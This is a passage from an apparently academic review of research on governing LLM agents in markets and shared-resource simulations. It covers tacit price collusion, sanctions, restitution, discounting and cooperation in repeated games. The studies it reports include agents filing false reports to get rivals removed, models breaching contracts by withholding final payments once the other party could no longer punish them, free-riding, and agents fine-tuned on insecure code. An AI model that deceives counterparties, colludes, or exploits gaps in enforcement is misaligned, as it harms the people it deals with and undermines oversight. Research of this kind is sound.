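Prices and profits alone cannot show whether threats sustain an arrangement. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) duplicated running markets, forced one firm in the duplicate to cut its price for a single round, and compared the results with the original. They trained some agents against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that cheated. Playing against copies of themselves, both kinds charged about twice their costs and earned nearly the same profits. When a firm cut its price, the agents trained against the price-copying rival did not respond, while those trained against the cheating rival matched the cut in full.

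Researchers could use the same method to test the equilibrium claim for the governance graph. They would copy a market in which a firm is active, warned or fined, make the firm break the rules for one round, and measure whether it ends up with more than if it had complied. This is an experimental version of the one-shot deviation test. The experiment would also need to include cases where both firms break the rules together, because dividing the market is profitable only when both do it.

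### Restitution, removal and occasional enforcement

Taking back a violator's gain can work better than removing the violator. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a simulated fishing ground where language models share a stock of fish with one greedy outsider. Despite social pressure, the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the pool, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs each. Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return of the catch worked less well.

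Speed probably explains part of this. If the stock collapses in two rounds, a sanction that takes effect in the third is too late, and ejection lets the outsider keep the fish it has already taken. Immediate restitution also removes the gain before any discounting applies, so it can deter a member that gives no weight to the future. The experiment is weaker evidence about deterrence, because returning the catch protects the stock even if the outsider never changes its behaviour. Two of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

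Removal has another weakness if members supply the evidence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing fleets, with half of the agents in each population made prone to misconduct. Any report immediately and permanently removed the accused agent. Misbehaving agents filed false reports to remove competitors, and in two of the three settings the rule removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the earlier condition on false alarms, this means that q had risen nearly to p.

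Some of these agents were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, with no examples of false reporting. In the fishing setting, the same agents reported mostly real violations, apparently because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. Ye and Steinhardt then stopped removing agents after a single report and instead gave each agent a reliability score, which fell faster with each repeated false report. Their best version wrongly removed half as many well-behaved agents while catching the same share of badly behaved ones. Its penalties rise with repeated offences, but it also gives removed agents no way to return.

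Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, tested occasional enforcement in a Stackelberg duopoly, a market in which one firm chooses first and the other responds. Two Gemini 2.5 agents played under five regimes. Stated norms alone made no difference. Norms combined with a chance of enforcement improved behaviour, but Bojja and E call the improvement only "directional". The agents were predatory only about 13 per cent of the time even without governance, which left limited room for improvement.

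They also found that agents settled into a pattern early and kept to it. If that is common, a sanction in the first few rounds may achieve more than the same sanction later, and a return path may have little effect on an agent whose habits have formed. The graph's first warning, which carries no penalty, would then come when a penalty would have the most effect.

### Whether language models discount and respond to incentives

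Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, argue that a governance graph can make compliance each agent's best response by changing the payoffs. This requires agents that weigh later payoffs against present ones. Tran and Yu show that training can produce such agents. They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that copied its last price, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earned more reward. The model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level when the training gave weight to later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9, and to undercut its rival when only the current round counted.

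The trained models learned only from responses they were already inclined to try. A costly price war would have been profitable against a rival that cheated repeatedly, but no language model discovered this without help. When a price war was forced in one of every ten responses during training, all four of the main model's training runs learned to use it, though mostly only in situations like those where it had been forced. A return path that requires an unusual sacrifice, such as a period of heavy losses, may therefore need explicit instructions.

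Models that companies use without such training get their goals from a prompt, and they often respond to incentives much as a self-interested player would. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carry out supply contracts over 11 weeks. The other party kept to the contract until the model broke it, and then stopped dealing. The models broke between 16 and 90 per cent of contracts, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when buying, typically because it withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier could no longer punish it.

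Adding a prohibition to the prompt, or telling the models that they would deal with the other party again, reduced breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. A prohibition worked here but failed in the Cournot market, so neither result is a safe guide to prompts in general. Compliance also lowered the models' earnings, so the people who deploy them have a reason to leave such instructions out.

Models respond very differently to a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds with an announced end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when self-interest gave it no reason to. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. None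 of the three followed the full backward argument from cooperation to defection. Gemini 3 Pro applied it only to the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly ignored it, and GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent did.

Cooperation can last when models do not know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played 15 rounds without any information about the game's length, and cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time throughout. With that game's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5, so cooperation could be an equilibrium even if the models were only moderately patient.

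A single δ may still describe these agents badly. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's stated preferences follow hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future payoffs drops steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent gives a payoff t rounds away a weight of 1/(1 + t/2), and a violation gains it 6 at once but loses it 10 three rounds later. The loss is worth only 4 today, so the agent violates. If the same choice is ten rounds away, the gain is worth 1 and the loss 1.33, so the agent plans to comply. A sanctioned agent of this kind might accept a return path intending to comply afterwards, then violate as soon as it could. However, stated preferences are weak evidence of how a model will act in a market, since Tran and Yu found that most models that wrote about price wars never started one.

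Where members enforce the rules themselves, a return path also depends on their willingness to forgive. Tran and Yu cite Akata and colleagues, who found that language models cooperate in repeated games but rarely forgive. A long memory may make some models even less forgiving. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B averaged a payoff of 5.00 when it reasoned from one past round and 2.80 when it reasoned from 80, while Llama-3.3-70B earned close to 5 with both short and long histories. Clearing old entries from the public record could therefore help some restored agents more than others.

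Groups of agents may also be unwilling to set up sanctions. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that wrote their own rules for a shared fund tended to avoid penalising one another. One group adopted "automatic" corrections to low contributions, but nothing in the simulation carried them out. An outside optimiser searching for rules that worked found a small punishment for free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave agents a choice between a group with costly sanctions and one without, and found that models built to reason at length often became free-riders. These results support a governance layer that does not rely on the agents to write or enforce its rules.

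Findings about one model may not hold for its successor. Affonso measured cooperation of 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. Two of the three models in the Cournot study were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 6 and 29 per cent of the time in Affonso's measurements. The later experiments described here include newer models, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, but none tests the governance graph again. Fines and return rules that suit one generation of agents need retesting when owners upgrade the agents.
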